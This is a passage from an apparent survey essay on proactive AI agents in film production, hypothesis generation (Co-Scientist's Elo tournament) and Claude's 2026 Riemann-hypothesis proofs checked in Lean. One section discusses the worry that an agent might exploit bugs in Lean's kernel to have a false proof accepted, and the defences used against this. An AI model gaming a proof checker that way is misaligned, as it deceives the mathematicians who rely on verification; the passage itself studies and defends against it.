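A simple calculation shows why choosing among finished clips can be so slow. Suppose the editor wants the keeper to be small in the frame, seen from above, and filmed with a still camera. If each of these appears in half of the clips independently, then one clip in eight has all three. Let q be the probability that a single clip suits her. If she generates n clips, the probability that at least one suits her is

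P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With four clips and q = 1/8, P is about 0.41. If she fixes the framing and the angle in advance, and the video model's output matches them, only the stillness of the camera is left to chance, so q rises to 1/2 and P to about 0.94. She would need 21 clips to get the same probability by selection alone.

These numbers are invented, and clips from one model may share the same faults, which would make generating more of them even less useful. But the calculation is consistent with the experience of one of CineAssist's interviewees, who could spend an afternoon on a single scene.

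Deciding early has a weakness too, because the editor may not know what she wants until she sees it. She might confirm a brief for a lonely keeper, then realise when the clip arrives that he should have been content. She may also see things in a finished clip that she likes but would never have asked for, much as researchers found the questions from CoQuest's less controllable setting more surprising.

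CHIEF's keyframes and CineAssist's 3D preview reduce this problem by letting creators judge and revise an approximation before they generate the video. A still image can't show whether a movement looks natural or whether two clips flow together, so someone still has to watch the result. It seems sensible to settle the story and the intended effect early, because much later work depends on them, and to leave until the end only what creators can't judge sooner.

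In HoLLMwood, a human check would probably work best right after the outline. A person could have deleted the sixth plot point in seconds, before the Writer turned it into chapters and scenes. Because the steps are separate, a check like this is easy to add, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

### The case for full automation

Many decisions in filmmaking don't need the creator's attention. Savytski and colleagues ran CHIEF's automatic mode for five rounds on a one-minute video about a man travelling to an interview, with 50 simulated viewers. The first version had a floating bag, a phone flashlight shining in a bright subway station, and a half-empty platform at rush hour. By the last round, the system had fixed all three. Almost anyone would want these corrections, and approving each one would have wasted the creator's time.

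Full automation also makes sense for drafts, where mistakes matter little. A HoLLMwood screenplay cost about $5.60 with GPT-4. A director who can see a rough version of an idea after 25 minutes can discard it and try another, which is hardly practical for a team that needs several days per attempt. This might give her more influence over the film, because she can compare whole approaches before committing to one. People who struggle to describe what they want may also find it easier to react to a complete draft than to answer questions beforehand.

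The experiments support automation more than the papers' emphasis on human control might suggest. Film-school experts preferred scripts that agents had revised among themselves, and viewers preferred clips based on CineAssist's automatic shot plans. None of the three 2026 studies shows that human decisions led to better results than automatic ones would have. HoLLMwood's lead over the simpler method grew when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, so agent teams may become more useful as models improve.

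By contrast, Savytski and colleagues observed that automatic rounds often removed old errors but introduced new ones. The simulated viewers were good at finding problems, but the system struggled to fix them consistently. The researchers conclude that automatic feedback works for local and technical faults, while long films need a creator. However, they used the automatic mode only for one-minute videos and the creator-driven mode for a ten-minute film, so they can't separate the creator's effect from the effect of length. A fairer test would give the planning agent and the students the same script and the same number of rounds, then show both films to an audience.

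The students might have good reason to reject the automatic film even if the audience preferred it. They made theirs to express their own thoughts about the future of AI, and a more popular film with a different message would not have done that.

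## Google's Co-Scientist: agents that plan and rank hypotheses

Letting agents judge one another's work is riskier in science than in film, because a hypothesis can appeal to everyone who reads it and still be false. Co-Scientist, a multi-agent system from Google, uses this kind of judging on a large scale. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system takes a research goal, writes hypotheses and plans for experiments, and ranks them in a tournament before a scientist chooses which to test.

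Google has not released the source code, but the 2026 version of the paper includes the agents' prompts and pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-plain English. The paper still reports results from agents running on Gemini 2.0, and lists Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 as newer models that could replace Gemini 2.0.

### One goal through the system

In the paper's running example, a scientist asks for a new explanation for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The explanation should involve a particular chemical change to proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus and come with a feasible experiment. Co-Scientist turns this request into a plan that lists preferences, qualities to look for (novelty and feasibility) and constraints. One constraint is that the hypothesis "should be correct", though an instruction can't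 guarantee that.

A Supervisor agent coordinates the other agents and keeps a queue of tasks for them. The first task goes to the Generation agent, which searches the literature and simulates discussions among experts. For ALS, it proposed that stress in the cell alters two pore proteins, which then hold on to a third protein, TDP-43, and disrupt transport into and out of the nucleus. It suggested looking for these changes in nerve cells grown from the cells of patients and healthy people.

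Each new hypothesis triggers the Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer. It looks for earlier research and breaks the hypothesis into assumptions that it can check separately. In the ALS example, it identified misplaced TDP-43 and faulty transport through the pores as already documented by other researchers. After the review, the hypothesis enters the tournament.

The pseudocode shows which agent triggers which:

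| Agent | What triggers it | What it does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The Supervisor's first task | Writes hypotheses | Reflection reviews each one |
| Reflection | A new hypothesis | Searches for evidence and checks assumptions | Ranking adds the hypothesis to the tournament |
| Ranking | A finished review, or an empty queue | Compares hypotheses in pairs | Their ratings change |
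| Evolution | An empty queue, once quality has stopped improving | Combines, simplifies or departs from the top five hypotheses | Reflection reviews each new version |
| Meta-review | An empty queue, once enough time has passed | Summarises common criticisms, and later writes the final overview | Other agents receive the criticisms, and the scientist receives the overview |

The Evolution agent never overwrites a hypothesis. Its new versions compete against the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. The Meta-review agent improves later work by adding advice to the other agents' prompts, without retraining the model. For example, if the goal is to find a drug for ALS and 90% of reviews include the concern that a candidate may not get from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent can tell the Reflection agent to check this every time.

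Co-Scientist's agents control more of the plan than those in the film-making systems, where designers mostly fixed the order of the steps. The Supervisor tracks whether new or revised hypotheses do better in the tournament, and gives more work to the more successful method. The results therefore affect what the agents do next as well as what the scientist eventually sees. The cycle ends when the number of hypotheses, or of matches per hypothesis, reaches a limit.

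### Ranking by simulated debate

The Ranking agent picks two hypotheses to compare, favoring those that are new, highly rated and similar to each other, as judged by a separate Proximity agent. If both rank highly, the model writes a debate that usually lasts three to five turns and ends by naming the better hypothesis. A single prompt asks the model to play a panel of experts and deliver the verdict, rather than having separate agents argue before a judge. Lower-ranked pairs get a shorter comparison. The debate prompt asks about validity, usefulness, detail and novelty, so a hypothesis can win for reasons other than being correct.

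The results feed into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and its new rating after the match is

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K determines how far one match can move a rating. Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1200. I will use K = 32, a common value in chess.

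A hypothesis gains more points for beating a higher-rated opponent than a lower-rated one. When two new hypotheses are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the loser loses 16, so their ratings become 1216 and 1184. If the winner is then compared with a hypothesis rated 1400, its expected score is about 0.26, so it would gain nearly 24 points for a win and lose about 8 for a loss.

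A hypothesis rated 1400 should win about 76% of its debates against one rated 1200, but that isn't the probability that it is true. As long as K is the same for every hypothesis, the winner of a debate gains as many points as the loser loses, and the average rating stays at 1200. Even a tournament among a hundred bad hypotheses would therefore produce a winner with a high rating.

A high rating is some evidence that an answer is correct. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, including when the researchers compared answers to the same question. The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings could be less reliable in open research, where there is no list of options and nobody knows the answer yet.

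Across 203 research goals, hypotheses written later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues see this as a sign of self-improvement and note that the agents don't optimise the rating directly. But the Evolution agent starts from the highest-rated hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent passes on criticisms from the debates. Building on highly rated hypotheses and avoiding past criticisms should raise later ratings even if the hypotheses get no closer to the truth.

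Experts preferred Co-Scientist's outputs to those of three ordinary models, but by less than the ratings might suggest. They ranked the four systems' outputs for 11 goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems if there are no ties.

### Persuasive ideas and true ones

The main objection to this kind of tournament is that agents judging other agents' ideas may favor persuasive ones over true ones. Gemini writes the hypotheses, reviews them, debates them and picks the winners, so a mistake that Gemini rates as plausible could survive every stage. The evaluation of HoLLMwood's screenplays had a similar weakness because GPT-4 was both Editor and judge. The stakes are higher here, since a laboratory can lose months testing a bad hypothesis.

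In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for checks from outside the model. They think we can trust a discovery when an independent verifier decides what counts as one. They mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. Of the 24 research systems they examined closely, only 38% reported any method for checking whether a finding was new.

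Co-Scientist's own test results give some support to the objection. Gottweis and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the Reflection agent's scores separated correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct hypothesis scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Standard review | Review with extra help |
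|---|---|---|
| GPQA questions, with web search added | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| GPQA questions, with Meta-review advice added | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Findings from recent biology papers, with Meta-review advice added | 0.521 | 0.597 |

These reviews are only slightly better than guessing, and the debates start from them. The evidence that Evolution makes hypotheses more accurate is also weaker than Gottweis and colleagues suggest. On GPQA, the best revised answer was correct 75.4% of the time and the best original answer 70.9%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 11 percentage points.

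Co-Scientist has some defences. The Reflection agent can search the literature rather than rely only on its own opinion. When it reviewed ideas from 200 published papers without searching, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With search, the average fell to 2.38, which is much more accurate for ideas that have already been published. When given a simple comparison prompt, the system tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Asking for a debate almost removed this bias and also improved the choice between two highly rated answers. However, neither search nor debate can replace finding out whether a hypothesis is true.

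### Where the scientist comes in

The scientist appears in the pseudocode only at the beginning, when she states the goal, and at the end, when she receives the overview. According to Gottweis and colleagues, she can also refine the goal after seeing some hypotheses, write reviews that the agents use, and enter her own ideas in the tournament. Afterwards, she chooses which proposals to test experimentally.

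In the drug study described below, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours making the final selection. The agents did almost everything in between. The scientist can stop the work, and automatic safety checks can also reject a goal or remove a hypothesis.

Scientists may help most during a run by adding their own ideas. Experts supplied their best guesses for 15 difficult biomedical goals, and the agents revised them. The revised guesses eventually got higher ratings than the hypotheses Co-Scientist generated alone. This suggests that people and agents do better together, although the evidence comes from the same ratings whose meaning is in doubt.

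Choosing only at the end has the same drawback as it does for films. The final overview draws on the ten highest-rated hypotheses. If a true but dull hypothesis loses its early debates, the scientist has to look far down the ranked list to find it. She can reject every proposal at the top and still not know what the tournament got wrong.

### Tests in the laboratory

Experiments are the best answer to the persuasion objection, because how well a proposal is written doesn't affect whether the drug works. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five.

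The researchers grew cells in small wells and treated them with each drug at eight concentrations, testing every concentration three times. After two to four days, they measured how many cells were still viable and calculated the IC50, the concentration that reduces viability by half. A promising drug has a low IC50 in leukaemia cells and a much higher one in other cells, which means it harms the cancer at doses the other cells can tolerate.

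Three of the five drugs inhibited the leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, with an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone had little effect in AML patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to previously untreated patients, and nobody has shown that this works.

For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against AML, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback. Experts then picked three candidates. Two had little effect on the cells, while the third, KIRA6, gave mixed results:

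| Cells | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | AML | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | AML | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Not AML | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | AML | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | AML | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the promising 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the TK6 control cells. However, Co-Scientist's proposal had focused on MOLM-13 cells, on the grounds that a mutation puts them under stress and should make them especially vulnerable to KIRA6. They were the least sensitive of all, and needed almost ten times as much of the drug as the control cells.

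KIRA6 may therefore be a useful lead even though the main prediction behind it failed. The proposal was long, detailed and coherent, and it had satisfied both the agents and the experts who chose it. This is what the objection would lead us to expect. It also shows why experiments are a good reply, since it took only one round of tests to expose the mistake. (KIRA6 isn't really an existing medicine either. Gottweis and colleagues define such candidates as drugs with an established safety profile, but the proposal itself notes that KIRA6 has never been through clinical trials.)

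Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a stronger joint effect than expected in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two in both.

Gottweis and colleagues summarise two further tests from separate papers. In the first, Co-Scientist suggested three targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at two of these targets reduced fibrosis in lab-grown miniature livers without poisoning the cells.

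In the second test, researchers asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter new hosts. This is the cleanest test of the ranking because the researchers already knew the answer, but it covers only one question, which they chose.

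The experiments can't show how much the ranking contributed, because every leukaemia drug tested came from Co-Scientist's suggestions and experts then chose among them. A better test would include some low-ranked drugs and hide the rankings from the people running the experiment. If the high-ranked drugs worked more often, that would suggest the tournament helped identify better drugs.

Experiments are also too slow to test every hypothesis. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google and MIT FutureTech, in which nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Agents that write hypotheses faster will make this backlog longer. A ranking is most useful when laboratories can test only a few ideas, but its mistakes are also hardest to notice then. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a proof checker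 can test each step of an argument, as one did for Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Agents that choose the topic

Co-Scientist starts from a question that somebody wants answered. *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes VirSci, in which agents choose the question too. Each agent has the research background of a real scientist, with the name removed. The program picks a leader at random, and the leader invites collaborators, who can decline. An agent's chance of being invited is proportional to one plus the number of times it has worked with the leader, so an agent that has worked with the leader four times is five times as likely to be invited as one that never has.

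The team then discusses possible topics. Once the agents agree, the leader writes down the topic, and any agent that isn't interested can leave. This comes close to self-direction, although the designers fixed the five stages of the work and its final output, the abstract of a research paper.

VirSci's agents also rate their confidence in their own proposals, then vote on the novelty of the three ideas with the highest confidence. When voting, they see the ideas and related papers but not the earlier discussion, much as in blind peer review. This should limit the influence of whichever agent argued best, though a well-written idea could still beat a better one.

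When both systems used GPT-4o, human raters gave VirSci's ideas an average novelty score of 5.24, compared with 4.94 for ideas from AI Scientist, a single-agent system. VirSci also scored higher for feasibility and expected effectiveness. Su and colleagues' automatic measure gives higher scores to abstracts that differ from older papers but resemble later, highly cited ones. Its scores correlated with human ratings of novelty at 0.52. Neither measure tests whether an idea is true, and the system runs no experiments. Su and colleagues stress that human oversight is needed, but no person takes part between the choice of the leader and the finished abstract.

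### A researcher who reviews each idea

*Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) leaves many more decisions to the user. It breaks papers down into their purpose, their mechanism (the proposed solution) and their method of evaluation. A researcher supplies a few papers, and the system finds others, some on the same topic and some from distant fields. She can then choose what to combine, for example the purpose of one paper with the mechanism of another, or let the system choose. The system writes ideas based on that combination.

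When the user selects an idea, a novelty checker compares it with ten related papers. If it finds too much overlap, it suggests replacing one part, such as the mechanism. The user can accept the suggestion, change the verdict or go back and start from different parts. The checker's verdicts matched expert labels on only 81% of 43 test ideas, so the user has good reason to make the final decision.

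Twenty-two computer-science researchers tried Scideator and a simpler tool that used the same model. They rated Scideator higher for creative support, with a median of 70.5 out of 100 against 61.0. The novelty checker did not significantly increase their confidence in their own assessments. It changed their minds most when it labeled an idea "not novel", which they could verify by reading the overlapping paper. A "novel" label is harder to confirm because the researcher would have to establish that no such paper exists.

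One participant paid little attention to the checker's explanations because "reasons can be kind of made up", and relied on the papers it had found. This is sensible when a judge is persuasive, and it suggests that Co-Scientist's users might learn more from the evidence in its reviews than from the verdicts of its debates.

The three systems divide the work as follows:

| Phase | Question | Co-Scientist | VirSci | Scideator |
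|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Who sets the goal? | Scientist | Agents, within a fixed task | Researcher |
| Planning | Who divides it into sub-goals? | Supervisor | Designers, through a fixed workflow | Designers, through a fixed workflow |
| Process | Who starts each step? | Supervisor and other agents | Fixed workflow | Researcher |
| Decision making | Who judges the result? | Ranking agent, then the scientist | Agents, by vote | Researcher, advised by the novelty checker |
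| All phases | Who can stop or undo it? | Scientist and automatic safety checks | Whoever runs the program | Researcher |

On the survey's scale, VirSci is proactive in all three phases. Co-Scientist is proactive in the process phase but shares planning and decision making with the scientist. Scideator produces ideas for the researcher but leaves most planning and decision making to her. Who chooses the topic affects whether anyone checks the result. A scientist who asked Co-Scientist a question has a reason to test the answer, but VirSci may write an abstract on a question no scientist has asked, so no one may have a reason to test it.

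## Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis

A program can check mathematical proofs more reliably than Co-Scientist's tournament can judge hypotheses. In 2026, two projects used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to work on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a "critical line" in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, if he was right, the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from the number expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,600 and the actual number is 78,498.

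### A partial result in August

In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. According to Anthropic, he left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner told Claude to try again. For the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which were other instances of Claude that each took on part of the work. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, checked their ideas against known zeros of the zeta function and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

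Claude agents raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. They didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros lie on the line.

Claude reached its result by combining several recent papers with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The recent papers had removed an assumption from techniques for studying the zeros that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973, namely that the hypothesis was true. Claude built a quadratic form, an expression like 3x² + 2y² + 2z² − w², in which zeros on the line produce positive parts and zeros off the line produce negative ones. It then used an inequality that requires only averages, which mathematicians can calculate from the primes without locating any zeros.

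A much simpler inequality of the same kind shows the idea. Let S be the sum of the coefficients and Q the sum of their squares. If S is positive, at least S²/Q of the coefficients must be positive. In the example, S = 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 6 and Q = 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18, so at least 36/18 = 2 coefficients are positive. (There are actually three, so the bound is true but not exact.)

### What Sumner gave and what Claude formed

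Sumner set the goal, decided to continue after 650 failures, and encouraged Claude. Claude formed the sub-goals, divided them among subagents, and decided how to check the result. It had subagents look for counterexamples, search 54 papers to see whether someone had already made the discovery, and prove the result again from scratch. Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

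The new target also came from Claude, though it is unclear how deliberately. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the original request, which suggests that Claude noticed something valuable along the way rather than deciding to give up on the hypothesis. The result was not quite a sub-goal either, because Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, and even a proof that 99.9% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions. Claude therefore answered a different question from the one Sumner asked, which is about as close to self-direction as an agent with an assigned goal can come. A customer who had ordered a specific product might object, but researchers usually welcome unexpected results.

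Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making progress. This is plausible, but the second session also used dozens of subagents and went much deeper, so the encouragement may have mattered less than the extra work. Sumner's most useful contribution may have been starting the second session.

The subagents' reviews had the same weakness as Co-Scientist's tournament, because the same model wrote and refereed the argument, so it was sensible for Claude to ask for a human expert. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee on a version that a computer could check.

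### The full proof in November

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note in which Alpöge describes how they divided the work.

The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which solves a similar problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 can be zero at no more than 100 points. If each zero has multiplicity 10, meaning the polynomial's first nine derivatives are also zero there, it can have at most 10 such points. High multiplicity therefore gives a much tighter bound. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to find anything like multiplicity among them.

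Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example concerns theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He and Claude were considering a chain of lifts in which each would do part of what multiplicity does. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

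Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general hypothesis. In August, Claude had reached a partial result with encouragement from a non-mathematician. The full proof in November came from working with Alpöge, a number theorist who supplied the central analogy. His expert guidance may explain the difference, but the second project also lasted weeks rather than days and could build on results that didn't exist in August. Nobody has reported giving Claude the same time and material without Alpöge, so the evidence for how much he contributed is largely his own account.

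### How a program judged the proof

Alpöge published no conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in theory, but the check has too many steps for that to be practical.

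The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it more than a year earlier. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not make the problem easier by wording it to suit their argument. Two programs confirmed that the theorem they proved matched Mathlib's statement.

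Outside mathematicians repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is needed because an author can "prove" anything in Lean by adding a convenient axiom. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

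By contrast, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of a rival proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through its 900 or so pages when programs had accepted Alpöge's proof within a day. (Masullo himself considers his draft far from ready, so the delay isn't only due to slow reading.)

### Whether agents could fool the checker

A proof checker is only useful if agents can't trick it. Lean accepts a proof only if a small component called the kernel accepts it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to, but Aaronson thinks a sufficiently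 motivated AI could almost certainly do it while the bugs remain.

One defence is to use several checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it will never accept a false statement. The communities checked Alpöge's proof with con-leche, Lean's official kernel and other checkers. They ran the checkers on an exported copy that could not execute code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

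These precautions make the verdict on Alpöge's proof much more reliable than GPT-4's verdict on the HoLLMwood screenplays. A sound checker accepts a proof only if it is correct, regardless of how it looks.

### What people still judge

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no valid proof of it could exist.

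A more misleading case is a correct proof of something less than the advertised result. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the same post, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might well think that a computer had verified the conjecture.

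Even checking the statement can take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement in a library that experts have vetted, but a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry of Lean proofs to help address this problem, since readers who don't know Lean have trouble telling whether the code proves the claimed result.

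People also decide whether a proof is worth having. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they were more interested in what a proof could teach them than in confirming it. Williams quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving one should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In late November, the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it offered either.

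Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. AI is speeding this up. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide. Explanation still lags well behind verification, because the guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

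### An algorithm that its authors checked

Researchers can also take an argument from an AI and check it themselves. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, presented a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

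The three researchers write that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that they then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. They therefore checked the argument themselves, as Lean did for Alpöge, and also explained it, which mathematicians have not yet finished doing for his proof.

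Their approach produces an argument written for people from the start, but its correctness depends on the authors' care. Three of the OpenAI papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a computer would catch. People also could not realistically check 17 million lines by hand. Researchers can write for people and still have a computer check their proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers in Lean.

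The spanning-tree result also shows why people still have to judge importance. The best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could be built. A linear-time method that used random choices already existed. The practical gain may therefore be negligible, but Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades. The result is valuable because it answers a question theorists care about, and a proof checker can't be used to assess that.

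The three cases divide the work as follows:

| | August result | November proof | Spanning-tree paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Sumner, though Claude's result answers a different question | Alpöge | Authors, presumably |
| Who divides it into sub-goals? | Claude | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly the AI, as far as the authors describe it |
| Who starts each step? | Claude, after Sumner restarts it | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Not described |
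| Who judges the result? | Subagents, then mathematicians and Lean | Proof checkers, with people judging the statement | Authors |
| Who can stop or undo it? | Sumner | Alpöge | Authors |

### Does theorem proving need proactive agents?

In their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues present theorem proving as a task that demands little proactivity from agents. Their example is Lean Copilot, a tool that suggests the next steps to someone writing a proof in Lean. Lean Copilot does need little proactivity, because the user chooses the theorem, builds the proof and decides which suggestions to keep. But the way one tool works is weak evidence of how much proactivity theorem proving requires.

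The generalisation was already doubtful in 2025. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, agents were even translating known proofs into Lean. In September, an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes as the last of a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days with limited human guidance.

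Theorem proving may suit proactive agents unusually well. A checker rejects a bad proof however confidently an agent presents it, so people can let agents try many ideas without assessing each one. Claude's first 650 ideas used computing time but misled nobody. Drug research and fiction have no test that is as easy to run.

Commentators disagree about how far this success extends beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams considers it possible that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two predictions are compatible, since no one has written a test for wedding plans, but they differ on how much outside mathematics can be tested.

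### Five levels of AI in research

Zimmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of AI involvement in mathematics and machine-learning research:

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Consultant | Answers specific questions | Asks and evaluates |
| 2: Typist | Writes code or text but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
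| 3: Collaborator | Carries out a task and improves its work | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4: Research associate | Runs one experiment or proof attempt after another | Sets the plan, steers and audits |

The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether the agent waits for instructions between tasks. At level 4, it can continue for hours or days. Zimmer and colleagues' longest session lasted over 20 hours. A project can use several levels at once.

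Lean Copilot fits best at level 2, although it can test its suggestions in Lean, which a pure typist could not do. The November proof seems to have moved from level 3 to level 4 as Claude's own suggestions replaced Alpöge's guidance. The spanning-tree paper is probably at level 4 too, but it describes the work too briefly to show how often its authors intervened.

The August attempt goes beyond level 4 in one respect. Zimmer and colleagues expect the researcher to bring a plan that covers goals, constraints, promising directions and failed approaches, but Sumner brought only the name of a problem. However, their level 4 allows for an agent that uncovers "something unexpected", so Claude's new target doesn't by itself take the attempt beyond that level. Unlike the scale in *ZGCM-1*, theirs has no further level for agents that identify their own objectives.

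Zimmer and colleagues also wrote in March 2026 that a high degree of certainty requires rigorous review by the researcher, which they considered "a feature, not a bug". Eight months later, mathematicians were certain that a proof was correct even though no one had read all of it. Researchers now only had to check the statement and the proof checkers to verify the proof, but they still had work to do to understand it.

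## Teams of agents without a human between steps

A program could check the proofs that Claude's subagents worked on, but most agent teams have no such checker. If no human reviews the work between steps either, the quality of the result depends on how the agents pass initiative to one another and whether any of them examines the whole result. To pass initiative, designers mostly use a fixed order, a coordinator that assigns tasks, a model that picks the next speaker, or agents that volunteer.

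### Fixed turns

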